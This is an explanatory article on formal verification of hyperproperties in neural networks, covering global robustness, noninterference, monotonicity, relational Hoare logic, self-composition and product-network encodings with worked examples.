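# Verifying Relational Properties and Hyperproperties of Neural Networks

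## Properties that compare several executions of a network

Neural network verification is the part of formal methods that tries to prove that a trained network meets a stated requirement on every input in some region, or to find an input on which it fails. Testing, by contrast, checks only a sample of those inputs. Most work so far concerns local robustness, the requirement that a small change to a given input, such as a photograph of a road sign, does not change the network's classification.

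One execution of a network (one pass on one input) shows whether an input near the photograph keeps the right label, so a single execution can violate local robustness. Many other requirements concern how the outputs of several executions compare, so no single execution can violate them. For example, a bank may want a guarantee that an applicant's gender never alters a credit decision, and an engineer may want a cruise controller to issue similar commands in similar traffic. Computer scientists call such requirements hyperproperties, and relational verification means proving or refuting them for a given program or network.

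### One varying input, then two

Take a classifier f, a reference input x₀ and a radius ε. The classifier is locally robust at x₀ if

∀x: ‖x − x₀‖ ≤ ε ⇒ class(f(x)) = class(f(x₀)).

The double bars measure distance, often by the largest change in any single coordinate (the ∞-norm), and class(·) picks the label with the highest score. The reference x₀ and its label are fixed and only x varies, so running the network once on a candidate x is enough to check whether it is a counterexample (Boetius and Leue, 2023, *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties*).

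The drawback is coverage. A thousand local proofs protect a thousand small neighbourhoods around known data points, and a network in service will very likely meet inputs that lie in none of them. Global robustness removes the reference point. Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks*, use a definition in which D is a box of admissible inputs, f is one output of the network, and δ is the largest output change the user will tolerate:

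∀x, x′ ∈ D: ‖x − x′‖∞ ≤ ε ⇒ |f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ δ.

Now both inputs vary. Suppose somebody runs the network on x and gets 7.3. That number is neither good nor bad until a second execution, on some x′ close to x, supplies something to compare it with. A counterexample is therefore a pair. (Papers disagree on the letters: Boetius and Leue use δ for the input distance and ε for the output gap.)

Global robustness cannot usefully require nearby inputs to have equal labels, as the local version does. Any two inputs in D can be joined by a straight line divided into steps no longer than ε, so if every step preserves the label, the network assigns the same label to every input in D. A useful classifier needs a decision boundary, and inputs just either side of it are close together but have different labels. The tolerance δ on a numerical output avoids this problem, but somebody has to choose δ. Boetius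 and Leue also describe an alternative in which the network has an extra output meaning "not robust here", and the requirement does not apply to inputs that receive it. *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* (Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues, 2024) instead requires equal labels only when the network assigns one of the two inputs its label with high confidence. This allows a decision boundary as long as the network's confidence is low near it.

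### Traces, properties and hyperproperties

The general theory comes from computer security. In *Hyperproperties*, Clarkson and Schneider (2009) model one run of a system as a trace, a sequence of states, and the system as the set T of all its traces. A trace property P is the set of acceptable traces, and the system satisfies P when T ⊆ P. For example, "never write to the network after reading a file" is a trace property because each run can be checked separately.

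A hyperproperty H is a set of sets of traces, each describing one acceptable system. A system with trace set T satisfies H when T ∈ H. Clarkson and Schneider give the example of a bound on mean response time over all runs. A run can't be judged alone, because a slow one may be acceptable if the others are quick enough. Their main case is noninterference, which requires that one user's actions on secret data have no effect on what a user without clearance observes. A run is allowed only if the system also has a matching run with the secret activity removed. Every trace property P corresponds to a hyperproperty, the set of all subsets of P, so hyperproperties generalize trace properties.

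This formalism is much simpler for a feed-forward network. Athavale and colleagues define the trace of an input x as the ordered list of values entering and leaving each layer when the network processes x. The network is deterministic, so x determines the whole list. "For all executions" therefore means the same as "for all inputs", which is why the formulas above quantify over x and x′ rather than traces.

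Some hyperproperties are tractable because of the form their violations take. A violation of a classical safety property shows up in a finite prefix of a trace, and nothing that follows can undo it. Clarkson and Schneider extend this idea to hyperproperties where the violation is a finite set of such prefixes. If a system exhibits that set, extending those traces or adding others cannot repair the violation. They call such hyperproperties hypersafety, or k-safety when the set never needs more than k traces. Every execution of a network ends after a fixed number of layers, so only the number of traces matters. A property is therefore k-safety if k inputs are always enough to demonstrate a violation, and ordinary safety is the case k = 1.

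Christakis, Eniser and colleagues (2022), in *Specifying and Testing k-Safety Properties for Machine-Learning Models*, illustrate the difference with a credit model. "A person with no income should be denied a loan" is a 1-safety property. The rule that an applicant who is denied a loan must still be denied if their income drops is a 2-safety property, because refuting it takes two executions, one for each income. They also specify a 20-safety property for a simulated lunar lander whose engine fires with some randomness. The program plays ten games from a hard starting position and ten from an easier one with matching random seeds, and the easier start must not produce fewer wins.

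Some hyperproperties are not k-safety for any k. Clarkson and Schneider consider a system that splits a secret into k shares, all of which are needed to reconstruct it, and must never output all k across its runs. For a fixed k, this requirement is k-safety. Requiring it for every k at once is still hypersafety, but it is not k-safety for any single k. Other requirements are not even hypersafety, because no finite set of runs can refute them. An example is the requirement that every label be the network's answer to at least one input. After any number of executions without the label "stop sign", the next input might still produce it.

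A hypersafety property also still holds after traces are removed from a system, so a proof of global robustness on D also holds on every smaller box inside D. Other hyperproperties can fail when traces are removed. Clarkson and Schneider describe a system that outputs 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit, choosing freely among them. Its possible outputs are the same whatever the secret is, but this stops being true if behaviours are removed until the system always outputs the secret bit.

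### The general form

Francobaldi, Lombardi and Lodi (2025), in *SMiLE*, a paper on training networks to satisfy such requirements, write the whole family as one implication. With Φ for the condition on the inputs and Ψ for the condition on the outputs, it reads

∀x₁, …, xₖ ∈ D: Φ(x₁, …, xₖ) ⇒ Ψ(f(x₁), …, f(xₖ)).

Three instances with k = 2 recur in the literature:

- Global robustness: ‖x − x′‖∞ ≤ ε ⇒ |f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ δ.
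- Noninterference, with the input split into a public part p and a secret part s: f(p, s) = f(p, s′) for all p, s and s′.
- Monotonicity in coordinate i: xᵢ ≤ x′ᵢ, with all other coordinates equal, ⇒ f(x) ≤ f(x′).

The noninterference formula looks different from the original security definition, in which every run must have a matching run without secret inputs. Because a network returns one output for each input, the matching run is the one on the same p with s set to some default value. If every f(p, s) equals f(p, default), then any two outputs for the same p are equal, as the formula requires. *Formalization of security* (2026) also treats noninterference as a typical example of hypersafety.

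Francobaldi and colleagues observe that the common cases share a narrower pattern, in which Φ bounds each coordinate of x − x′ and Ψ bounds f(x) − f(x′). Global robustness allows a small difference in every coordinate. Their version of fairness allows any difference in the protected features, none in the others, and a small gap in the output. If that gap is zero, the property is noninterference with the protected features as the secret. Monotonicity restricts the sign of the differences. A method that derives tight bounds on output differences from bounds on input differences therefore helps verify all of these properties.

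Some requirements do not quite fit this form, such as Lipschitz continuity, which requires |f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ K‖x − x′‖. The permitted output gap depends on the inputs, so Boetius and Leue let Ψ refer to inputs as well as outputs.

Writing Φ correctly takes some care. The monotonicity formula printed in their paper orders the two inputs in coordinate i but leaves the other coordinates free. Two inputs that agree on coordinate i then satisfy the condition in both orders, so their outputs must be equal, and only a network that ignores every other coordinate can satisfy the formula. Requiring all other coordinates to be equal gives the intended property. A verifier would have checked either formula without flagging the mistake.

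The number of inputs in a formula can also be larger than k. Boetius and Leue express one fairness requirement over A inputs, one for each value of a sensitive attribute, and require all A to get the same label. Any violation (ties aside) includes two inputs with different labels, and those two alone are a counterexample.

### Proving something about a single execution

Relational methods build on tools for verifying properties of a single execution. These tools exploit the structure of a ReLU network, which alternates affine and ReLU steps. An affine step computes weighted sums of the previous layer's values and adds constants. A ReLU step then replaces each result c by max(0, c). The affine steps are easy to reason about exactly, but the ReLUs are difficult because each one outputs 0 when its input is negative and leaves a positive input unchanged.

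A small network with one input shows the tools at work. Let

g(t) = ReLU(t) − ReLU(t − 1), for t in [−1, 2].

The function g(t) is 0 when t is negative, t when t is between 0 and 1, and 1 when t is larger, so its true maximum is 1. Suppose we want to prove that g(t) never exceeds 1.2.

The tool that takes the least computation is interval arithmetic, which pushes a lower and an upper bound through the network layer by layer. The first ReLU has inputs in [−1, 2] and outputs in [0, 2]. The second has inputs in [−2, 1] and outputs in [0, 1], so the bound on their difference is [0 − 1, 2 − 0] = [−1, 2]. This is correct but too loose to prove anything about 1.2. A difference of 2 would require t = 2 in the first ReLU and t ≤ 1 in the second, but t is the same in both. The bound is loose because interval arithmetic keeps a range for each neuron and drops every relationship between neurons.

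Linear relaxation keeps some of the connections. Call a ReLU with input bounds l ≤ c ≤ u unstable if l < 0 < u, so that either behaviour may occur. (If u ≤ 0 or l ≥ 0 the ReLU is stable, and one linear formula describes it exactly.) For an unstable ReLU with output d, Ehlers (2017), in *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks*, used the three inequalities

d ≥ 0, d ≥ c, d ≤ u(c − l)/(u − l).

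Together they enclose the graph of the ReLU in a triangle, hence the name triangle relaxation. When every ReLU is replaced by its triangle, finding the largest possible output is a linear program, which solvers handle quickly. In the example, the first ReLU is at most 2(t + 1)/3 and the second is at least max(0, t − 1). The difference between these two bounds is largest at t = 1, where it equals 4/3. This is tighter than the bound of 2 but still above 1.2.

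Tighter bounds l and u on the hidden neurons give smaller triangles. Ehlers starts from interval arithmetic, then minimises and maximises each neuron's value with the linear program and rebuilds the triangles from the results. The process can run several times.

An exact description needs a way to say "one behaviour or the other". Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, attach to each unstable ReLU a binary variable a and impose

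d ≥ 0, d ≥ c, d ≤ u·a, d ≤ c − l(1 − a), a ∈ {0, 1}.

Setting a = 1 leaves d = c with c ≥ 0, and setting a = 0 leaves d = 0 with c ≤ 0, so the constraints describe exactly the ReLU's graph. The whole network becomes a mixed-integer linear program (MILP) with one binary variable per unstable ReLU and none for the stable ones. For g, which has two unstable ReLUs, the program returns the exact maximum, 1. If a may take any value between 0 and 1, the same constraints reduce to Ehlers's triangle relaxation. The third inequality then gives a ≥ d/u, and substituting this into the fourth gives d ≤ u(c − l)/(u − l).

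With thirty unstable ReLUs, an exact solver faces up to 2³⁰, about a billion, settings of the binary variables. Solvers rarely have to visit more than a small part of them, but how many they visit depends heavily on the neuron bounds l and u. Tjeng and colleagues measured this on a convolutional classifier of handwritten digits, asking whether any pixel changes of up to 0.1 could alter its labels. When they computed the bounds for the small region around each image, solving the MILP took an average of 0.08 seconds and about 2 search nodes. When they computed the bounds as if the input could be any valid image, but left the question unchanged, the averages rose to 56 seconds and about 650 nodes. The same difficulty arises with global properties, whose inputs range over the whole domain rather than a small region.

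Branch and bound uses the relaxation to reach exact answers. Fukuda and colleagues describe the usual procedure for one execution. A fast approximate verifier first bounds the output over the whole region. If the bound proves the property, the procedure stops. Otherwise, the verifier returns a candidate counterexample, which may exist only in the relaxation, so the procedure runs the real network on it to check. If the counterexample is not real, the procedure picks an unstable ReLU and splits the problem into two cases, one where that ReLU's input is negative and one where it is positive. The ReLU is linear in each case, so it needs no triangle relaxation. The procedure repeats these steps on both cases, splitting further as needed, until the bounds prove every case or it finds a real counterexample.

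For g and the target 1.2, the relaxation's worst point is t = 1. The network's true output there is g(1) = 1, so the alarm is false. Splitting on the first ReLU gives two cases. For t ≤ 0, the first ReLU outputs 0, the second ReLU's input is at most −1, and g is 0. For t ≥ 0, the first ReLU outputs exactly t, so g is at most t − max(0, t − 1), which never exceeds 1. Both cases are below 1.2, so one split completes the proof. Splitting the second ReLU first would also work. In a network with thousands of unstable ReLUs, the choice matters a great deal, and trying every option would take more computation than it saved. Fukuda and colleagues point to a standard shortcut that uses the dual of the linear program (an equivalent problem built from the same constraints). The dual expresses the output bound as a sum with separate terms for each neuron, and these terms can be used to estimate how much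 splitting that neuron would improve the bound.

A verifier is sound if it never proves a false property, and complete if it eventually decides every property, true or false. Interval arithmetic and the triangle relaxation are sound because their ranges always contain the true outputs. They are incomplete because, for example, neither can prove that g never exceeds 1.2, although this is true. The MILP encoding is complete. Branch and bound over individual ReLUs is also complete if it solves its linear programs exactly, because a network has finitely many ReLUs and only a linear program remains once the sign of every ReLU's input is fixed. Completeness doesn't guarantee a short running time, and Tjeng and colleagues remark that under a time limit a complete verifier behaves like an incomplete one. For one digit classifier, however, they produced either an adversarial example or a proof of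 robustness for every test image, with adversarial examples for 4.38% of them.

### A two-neuron running example

All of these tools take one input region and bound one output. Global robustness asks about the gap between two outputs, and methods differ a good deal in how much of the link between the two executions they preserve. A network small enough to work out by hand makes such differences visible:

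f(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), for x in [−1, 1].

The hidden layer computes x and −x, and the output adds their ReLUs. Only the first ReLU is nonzero for positive x, and only the second for negative x, so f(x) = |x|. Both ReLUs are unstable on this domain. The goal is to find the smallest δ for which global robustness holds with ε = 0.1.

The triangle inequality gives an upper limit. For any x and x′,

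|x| = |(x − x′) + x′| ≤ |x − x′| + |x′|,

so |x| − |x′| ≤ |x − x′|. Swapping x and x′ gives the same limit for |x′| − |x|. Two inputs at most 0.1 apart therefore have outputs at most 0.1 apart. The pair x = 0.1, x′ = 0 attains the limit, since f(0.1) = 0.1 and f(0) = 0. The exact answer is δ = 0.1: the property holds for every δ from 0.1 upwards, and for any smaller δ that pair is a counterexample.

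## Proofs about two executions of a program

The proof that δ = 0.1 for the two-neuron network relied on the fact that f(x) = |x|. Nobody has such a simple formula for a large network, or for most programs. Researchers in program verification have therefore developed ways to relate two executions without first working out what each one computes. Much of this work aims to prove that a program's public output reveals nothing about its secret input.

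### Noninterference for programs

Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, defined noninterference for a machine that several people share. Users issue commands, each command may change the machine's state, and the state determines what each user sees. Let w be a sequence of commands, each tagged with the user who issued it. Write out(w, u) for what user u sees after the machine has processed w, and w∖G for what remains of w after deleting every command from a group of users G. Then G does not interfere with u if

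out(w, u) = out(w∖G, u) for every sequence w.

The same definition also applies to a set of commands instead of a group of users. Suppose the commands that create, write, modify or delete a certain file do not interfere with u. If the file did not exist at the start, u will always find that it does not exist, whatever other users do to it.

A program that turns one input into one output has no commands to delete, so the definition for programs varies the secret input instead. *Thirty-seven years of relational Hoare logic* (Naumann, 2020) lists this definition among its examples of relational properties. It requires any two terminating executions with equal public inputs to have equal public outputs. We can test it on the following four-line program, where p is a public whole number, zero or larger, and s is a secret whole number.

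```
1  z := s;  y := p
2  while y > 0 do  z := z + y;  y := y − 1
3  z := z − s
4  output z
```

Line 1 puts the secret into z, line 2 adds p + (p − 1) + … + 1, and line 3 subtracts the secret. For p = 3 and s = 5, z takes the values 5, 8, 10 and 11 in the loop, and the output is 6. The output is always p(p + 1)/2, so the program satisfies noninterference. An analysis that tracked only which variables feed into which would raise a false alarm, because s feeds into z and the program outputs z. Goguen and Meseguer made a similar complaint about the information-flow techniques of their day, which followed every potential flow and produced many cases that could not occur.

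Without line 3, the program leaks. On p = 3 and s = 5 it outputs 11, but this trace alone doesn't show the leak, because a program that ignores s and outputs p + 8 gives the same result. A system with only one trace always satisfies noninterference, because there is no other trace to compare it with. Refuting the property takes a second execution with the same p, such as p = 3 and s = 6, which outputs 12.

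The definition constrains only executions that terminate. A program that runs forever when s = 0 and otherwise outputs 1 satisfies it, although anyone who waits long enough can guess whether s is 0. Naumann calls such properties termination-insensitive. This limitation does not matter for feed-forward networks, which always terminate.

### Relational Hoare logic

Hoare logic is the standard system for proving properties of a single execution. Its judgements have the form {P} C {Q}, meaning that if the program C starts in a state satisfying P and terminates, its final state satisfies Q. Each programming construct has a rule, and the rule for loops requires an invariant, a condition that holds when the loop starts and that every pass through the loop preserves. Finding invariants is usually the hard part of a proof.

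Benton (2004), in *Simple Relational Correctness Proofs for Static Analyses and Program Transformations*, interpreted program properties as relations between two states, where Hoare logic uses conditions on one. He used this to prove that compiler optimizations preserve a program's meaning. The judgement of his relational Hoare logic relates two programs:

C ~ C′ : Φ ⇒ Ψ.

The judgement C ~ C′ : Φ ⇒ Ψ means that if C and C′ start in a pair of states related by Φ, then either both run forever or both terminate in states related by Ψ. Naumann's version is weaker because, like the definition of noninterference above, it constrains only pairs of executions that both terminate. C and C′ may be the same program. For example, noninterference for the four-line program is C ~ C : p = p′ ⇒ z = z′, where a prime marks the variables of the second execution.

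The simplest rule for loops applies when both executions always agree on whether to continue. Let e and e′ be the loop conditions and I a relation between the two states. If

- I implies that e and e′ are both true or both false, and
- C ~ C′ : I ∧ e ∧ e′ ⇒ I,

then

while e do C ~ while e′ do C′ : I ⇒ I ∧ ¬e ∧ ¬e′.

The proof for the four-line program works backwards from z = z′. Line 3 subtracts s in one execution and s′ in the other, so the relation just before it must be z − s = z′ − s′. This suggests the invariant

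I: y = y′ and z − s = z′ − s′.

Line 1 establishes I, because it makes both differences zero and sets y and y′ to the same public input. I also implies that the loop conditions y > 0 and y′ > 0 agree. Each pass adds y to z and the equal amount y′ to z′, then lowers both counters by 1, so I still holds afterwards. This completes the proof, which doesn't use the fact that the program computes p(p + 1)/2. With p = 3, s = 5 and s′ = 9, z takes the values 5, 8, 10, 11 while z′ takes 9, 12, 14, 15. The gap stays 4 until line 3 removes it.

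This loop rule does not help when a secret affects the number of passes. Relational logics have other rules for such cases, some of which let one program take a step while the other waits. The general rule for two if statements has four premises, one for each combination of branches that the executions can take.

### Running one copy after the other

Self-composition avoids the need for a special logic. Make a copy C′ of the program with every variable renamed, and run C; C′ as a single program. Because the two halves share no variables, neither affects the other, and noninterference becomes an ordinary Hoare judgement:

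{p = p′} C; C′ {z = z′}.

With self-composition, any verifier that handles single executions can attempt a proof about two. Gilles Barthe, Pedro D'Argenio and Tamara Rezk named the technique in 2004 in work on information-flow security, and Tachio Terauchi and Alex Aiken soon developed it further. Naumann traces the idea to a 1983 paper by Nissim Francez, who also stated many of the rules of relational Hoare logic.

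The drawback becomes clear at the semicolon between C and C′. At that point z has its final value and the primed copy has not started, so I is useless: y is 0 while y′ does not yet have a value. The proof must instead describe what C computed. The loop invariant for the unprimed copy is

y ≥ 0 and z = s + (p(p + 1) − y(y + 1))/2,

and the primed copy needs the same one with primes. When a loop ends, y = 0 and the formula gives z = s + p(p + 1)/2. Linear conditions cannot replace it. The assertion at the semicolon must guarantee that z equals whatever C′ is going to output, so it has to fix z at p(p + 1)/2 for every p, and no combination of linear equations and inequalities does that.

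Farzan and Vandikas (2019), in *Reductions for Automated Hypersafety Verification*, remark that sequential self-composition often needs invariants well beyond what modern solvers can find, even for very simple programs. It is still complete in theory because, as Naumann points out, every true relational judgement about terminating executions can be turned into a true judgement about one program, which Hoare logic can already prove. The advantage of relational rules is therefore simpler proofs, not completeness in the usual sense. Francez ended his paper by asking for a formal account of when they simplify a proof, and Naumann considered that question still open in 2020. Naumann's alternative criterion, alignment completeness, is whether a logic can reproduce the proofs available from different ways of pairing up the steps of two executions. *Making Relational Hoare Logic Alignment Complete*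 (2022) presents a logic that meets this criterion for a general class of pairings.

### Running both copies in step

Since the copies share no variables, their statements can interleave in any order without changing the results. A product program uses this freedom to keep corresponding steps together:

```
1  z := s;  z′ := s′;  y := p;  y′ := p′
2  while y > 0 do  z := z + y;  z′ := z′ + y′;  y := y − 1;  y′ := y′ − 1
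3  z := z − s;  z′ := z′ − s′
4  output z, z′
```

This product program is still an ordinary program, so an ordinary verifier can check it, but its loop invariant is the simple relation I. The single loop condition y > 0 controls both copies, so the proof must also establish that y > 0 and y′ > 0 always agree. Otherwise the product would stop one copy too early or run it too long, and it would no longer represent every pair of executions of the original.

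An alignment is a choice of which steps of the two copies to pair. If the alignment is good, the invariant only has to describe how the copies differ. Otherwise, one copy may have computed values that the other has not reached yet, so the invariant must describe what each copy has computed so far.

Strict lockstep is not always the best alignment. Naumann compares two programs that compute the factorial x!, one of which does nothing on every other pass through its loop. Lockstep pairs a working pass with an idle one, and the values drift apart. Matching two passes of the slow program with each pass of the fast one restores a simple invariant, that the counters and the partial products are equal. In another of his examples, a program adds up the numbers in a list and skips any marked as deleted. Two lists with the same undeleted numbers in the same order should give the same sum. The alignment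 here has to depend on the data, so that when one copy of the program reaches a deleted number, it moves past it alone. A more general loop rule allows this by using separate conditions for when the left copy moves, when the right copy moves and when both do.

Even with the right alignment, a proof can still require some numerical reasoning. Naumann, following Francez, considers a proof that x! > 2ˣ for x > 3, where one program multiplies z by x, x − 1, …, 1 and the other multiplies z′ by 2 x times. The natural alignment runs the two loops in lockstep. The invariant "z = z′ = 1 or z > z′" is too weak, because the last pass multiplies z by 1 and z′ by 2, so z′ overtakes z if z was only slightly larger. Naumann's invariant therefore requires z > 2z′ after the first multiplication, while any passes remain. This fails for x = 4, so he proves that case separately.

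### More executions, and searching for an alignment

Some properties relate more than two executions. For instance, checking that a comparison function is transitive takes three calls, because if it ranks a above b and b above c, it should rank a above c. In 2016 Marcelo Sousa and Işıl Dillig introduced Cartesian Hoare logic, which extends relational Hoare logic to any fixed number k of executions. Its judgements have a precondition over k initial states and a postcondition over k final states. According to *Proving Hypersafety Compositionally* (2022), the logic aligns loops through a limited set of rules, and a derivation with these rules implicitly builds a product program.

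Choosing an alignment by hand gets harder as k grows. If one copy moves at a time, two executions of ten steps each can interleave in 184,756 ways, and three in more than five trillion. Farzan and Vandikas give the example of a program that multiplies two numbers by repeated addition, where the goal is to prove that (a + b)·c = a·c + b·c. This takes three copies, with outputs x₁, x₂ and x₃, and the claim x₁ = x₂ + x₃. The alignment that works pairs the first a passes of copy 1 with copy 2 and its remaining b passes with copy 3, so that x₁ = x₂ + x₃ holds after every paired pass. Running the copies one after another requires the nonlinear assertion x₁ = (a + b)·c, and running all three in lockstep fails because they make different numbers of passes (a + b, a and b).

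Farzan and Vandikas's algorithm searches for the alignment and the proof together. Two interleavings are equivalent if one can be turned into the other by swapping neighbouring statements from different copies, so a verifier needs only one interleaving from each equivalence class. A set with at least one from every class is called a reduction, and each sensible product program corresponds to one. The algorithm keeps a finite collection of assertions and checks whether they suffice to verify every interleaving in some reduction. If they do, the property holds. If not, the check returns a finite set of interleavings that rules out every candidate reduction, a prover supplies new assertions for them, and the check repeats. Farzan and Vandikas prove that this check is undecidable if it has to consider every reduction, meaning that no algorithm can always answer it. They therefore restrict it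 to a large family of reductions that a finite automaton can describe.

Property-directed self-composition, by Shemer and colleagues, starts from a fixed list of conditions such as x = x′ and looks for an alignment that depends on which of them currently hold. *Software Verification of Hyperproperties Beyond k-Safety* (Beutner and Finkbeiner, 2022) treats this search as a game. At each turn, one player chooses which copies take a step, and the opponent chooses any next state consistent with the listed conditions. The game is finite, so an algorithm can solve it. A winning strategy for the first player gives both an alignment and an invariant. In one example, one of the two programs being compared runs an inner loop twice as often as the other. The paper's tool, HyPA, proves in a few seconds that their outputs are equal, using an invariant that includes y₁ = 2y₂. Neither sequential composition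 nor lockstep can prove this with linear invariants alone.

Freely interleaving two recursive programs requires two stacks, one for each program's unfinished calls, but an ordinary recursive program has only one. Cheng and Farzan (2025), in *Products of Recursive Programs for Hypersafety Verification*, keep only the interleavings in which calls and returns nest properly, so that one stack is enough. They then define an infinite family of schedules that select alignments from these interleavings. Each resulting product is an ordinary recursive program that existing verifiers can check.

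One example is division by repeated subtraction. The function div(n, d) returns 0 if n < d, and otherwise returns div(n − d, d) + 1. Proving that n ≤ n′ implies div(n, d) ≤ div(n′, d) by sequential composition requires a complete description of integer division. If the two executions run in lockstep, n ≤ n′ implies n − d ≤ n′ − d, so the inequality between the inputs holds for each pair of recursive calls, and adding 1 to both results preserves the inequality between the outputs. A related property, that n = 2n′ implies div(n, d) ≥ 2·div(n′, d), needs a different alignment, with two calls in the execution on n for each call in the execution on n′.

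### Properties that mix "for all" and "there exists"

All of these methods prove that a property holds for every combination of k executions. Some properties instead require a suitable execution to exist. Beutner and Finkbeiner describe a program with a public input l and a secret input h. If h > l, it outputs l plus an arbitrary natural number. Otherwise it outputs the larger of l and an arbitrary natural number. In both cases every number from l upwards is a possible output, so the output reveals nothing about h. But the program violates the definition of noninterference used so far, because two executions with the same l can produce different outputs just by making different arbitrary choices.

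Generalized noninterference fits this program better. For any two executions π and π′, it requires a third execution π″ with the public inputs and outputs of π and the secret inputs of π′. This is not k-safety for any k, because k executions alone cannot prove a violation when the program may have another that serves as π″.

Self-composition does not help here either, because a verifier given three copies would try to prove that every choice in the third copy leads to a match, when the property requires only one such choice. Beutner and Finkbeiner extend their game so that the player looking for a proof also makes the third copy's choices, in response to the opponent's moves in the other copies. This can fail even when the property is true, because the player may have to choose a number before knowing which number it has to match. Alignment can solve this problem too. In one of their examples,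 the player first runs the opponent's program until it has fixed the value to be matched, then lets the other program choose the same value. The tool must therefore search for the alignment and the choices together.

### What carries over to networks

A feed-forward network has no loops or recursion, so every execution passes through the same layers in the same order. A proof can therefore align two copies layer by layer without searching for an alignment. The network is also deterministic, so proving noninterference doesn't require a search for a matching execution.

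The remaining difficulty is relating the two copies at each layer. Affine steps preserve exact relations, much as the loop above preserved z − s = z′ − s′, because the constants cancel and applying the weights to the gap between the inputs gives the gap between the outputs. A ReLU, however, behaves like an if statement, and the two executions can take different branches. In the running example, x = 0.05 and x′ = −0.05 take opposite branches at both neurons. The four-premise rule for if statements would cover a single neuron exactly, but a layer of 50 such neurons has up to 4⁵⁰ combinations of branches. Verifiers therefore usually replace the exact relation with inequalities that limit how far apart the copies can be. As in the factorial proof, an inequality that holds at one step can be too weak to prove what a later step needs, and a deep network has many steps where this can happen.

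## Self-composition with an ordinary verifier

Self-composition works for networks much as it does for programs. Two copies of f, one taking x and the other x′, form a product network that maps (x, x′) to (f(x), f(x′)). For the running example, this network has four hidden neurons, ReLU(x), ReLU(−x), ReLU(x′) and ReLU(−x′), with no connections between the two copies.

A single execution of the product network shows whether a pair of inputs violates global robustness, so a verifier for single executions can try to prove the property. Fukuda and colleagues say that most relational verifiers for neural networks start from copies of the network like these.

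### Auxiliary networks for inputs and outputs

Ordinary verifiers expect a question in a particular form, in which the inputs range over a box and some output must never be negative. Global robustness does not have this form, because the pairs at most ε apart do not make up a box and the requirement compares two outputs. Boetius and Leue bridge the gap with two small auxiliary networks:

- The input network In takes a point w from a box and returns k inputs for f. As w ranges over the box, In must produce every combination of inputs that the property covers, and no others.
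- The satisfaction network Sat takes those inputs and the outputs of f, and returns a non-negative number exactly when the outputs comply.

Chaining everything together gives one network with one output:

h(w) = Sat(x₁, …, xₖ, f(x₁), …, f(xₖ)), where (x₁, …, xₖ) = In(w).

The property holds if and only if h(w) ≥ 0 for every w in the box. Whoever writes the specification sets the weights of In and Sat by hand, without training, so that they express the property exactly.

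Monotonicity shows how this works. Suppose a bank wants its credit score never to fall when an applicant's income rises and everything else stays the same. In has to produce two applicants who differ only in income, with the lower income first. Let w contain the shared features and two incomes a and b in either order. In gives min(a, b) to one applicant and max(a, b) to the other, and a single ReLU is enough for both. With r = ReLU(a − b),

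min(a, b) = a − r and max(a, b) = b + r.

For a = 50 and b = 30, r is 20 and the incomes become 30 and 50. For a = 30 and b = 50, r is 0 and the incomes stay the same. Every generated pair is in the right order, and every correctly ordered pair comes from some w. Sat only has to subtract the poorer applicant's score from the richer one's. If the poorer applicant scores 0.4 and the richer one 0.6, the result is 0.2 and the pair complies. If the scores are swapped, the result is −0.2 and the pair is a counterexample. Using one set of shared features also enforces the condition missing from Boetius and Leue's printed formula.

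For global robustness, w contains an input x and a shift τ whose coordinates lie between −ε and ε. In returns x and x + τ, using min and max to clip x + τ to the domain D. Sat returns δ minus the largest absolute difference between corresponding outputs, computing |a| as max(a, −a). For the fairness requirement over all A values of a sensitive attribute, In copies one applicant A times and sets the attribute to 1, 2, …, A in the copies. Boetius and Leue consider this requirement too simple for real use, because a network that never receives the attribute satisfies it automatically. Sat can also encode logical conditions by turning a comparison y₁ ≥ y₂ into the number y₁ − y₂, "and" into min, and "or" into max.

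The verifier must accept general computational graphs as well as plain sequences of layers, because Sat may need the inputs as well as the outputs, so some connections bypass f. Boetius and Leue suggested α,β-CROWN for this reason but ran no experiments. The verifier must also handle the extra ReLUs that do the clipping. When x is close to the edge of D, clipping may or may not change x + τ, so these ReLUs are unstable and need relaxing. A verifier that accepts linear constraints on its inputs can avoid this by imposing −ε ≤ x − x′ ≤ ε directly.

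Merging the copies into one model also hides from the verifier that they are copies. Bounds on a hidden neuron that hold for every input in D hold in both copies, so a verifier needs to compute them only once, but it computes them twice when given a single merged network. Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026), in *VNN-LIB 2.0*, also point out that the merged file is not the one the user will deploy. VNN-LIB is the standard language for posing questions to network verifiers. Its first version assumed one network with one input and one output, so users had to merge the copies beforehand. Version 2.0 allows several network declarations in one query, and an "equal-to" clause marks two of them as referring to the same model.

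### Repairing the definition of global robustness

Verifying a product network checks whatever property Sat expresses, even a useless one. For example, requiring any two inputs at most ε apart to have the same label is useless for most classifiers, because inputs connected by a chain of such small steps must then all share a label, and these chains cover the whole domain.

This argument requires a connected domain, where a continuous path inside the domain joins any two points. If the domain consists of pieces more than ε apart, no sequence of small steps crosses from one piece to another, and the pieces can have different labels. Athavale and colleagues describe two earlier fairness verifiers that use this. Both divide the inputs by categorical features and compare only inputs within the same part. But if the remaining features are continuous, each part must still get a single label, so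 changing a continuous feature such as income could never change a decision.

The output tolerance, the "not robust" label and the confidence threshold all repair the definition, but each has a weakness. An output tolerance δ lets the scores change by up to δ at each step of size ε. On the domain [−1, 1] with ε = 0.1, it takes twenty steps to go from −1 to 1, so f(−1) and f(1) may differ by up to 20δ. But the tolerance applies to scores, not labels, so when the two highest scores are nearly tied, a change much smaller than δ can still alter the label.

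Leino, Wang and Fredrikson proposed the "not robust" label, written ⊥, in 2021. Any path from inputs labelled A to inputs labelled B must then cross a band of ⊥ too wide for a single allowed perturbation to span. Boetius and Leue consider this an advantage for image classifiers, which may output ⊥ on meaningless noise. However, a network that outputs ⊥ everywhere satisfies the property, so a proof shows little without some measure of how often the network outputs a label other than ⊥.

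The confidence threshold of Athavale and colleagues needs no extra label. A classifier usually turns its n scores z₁, …, zₙ into probabilities with the softmax function,

softmax(z)ᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(zₙ)),

and its confidence, conf(f(x)), is the largest of these probabilities. With cond(x, x′) for the condition on the inputs and κ for the threshold, the property reads

∀x, x′: cond(x, x′) ∧ conf(f(x)) > κ ⇒ class(f(x)) = class(f(x′)).

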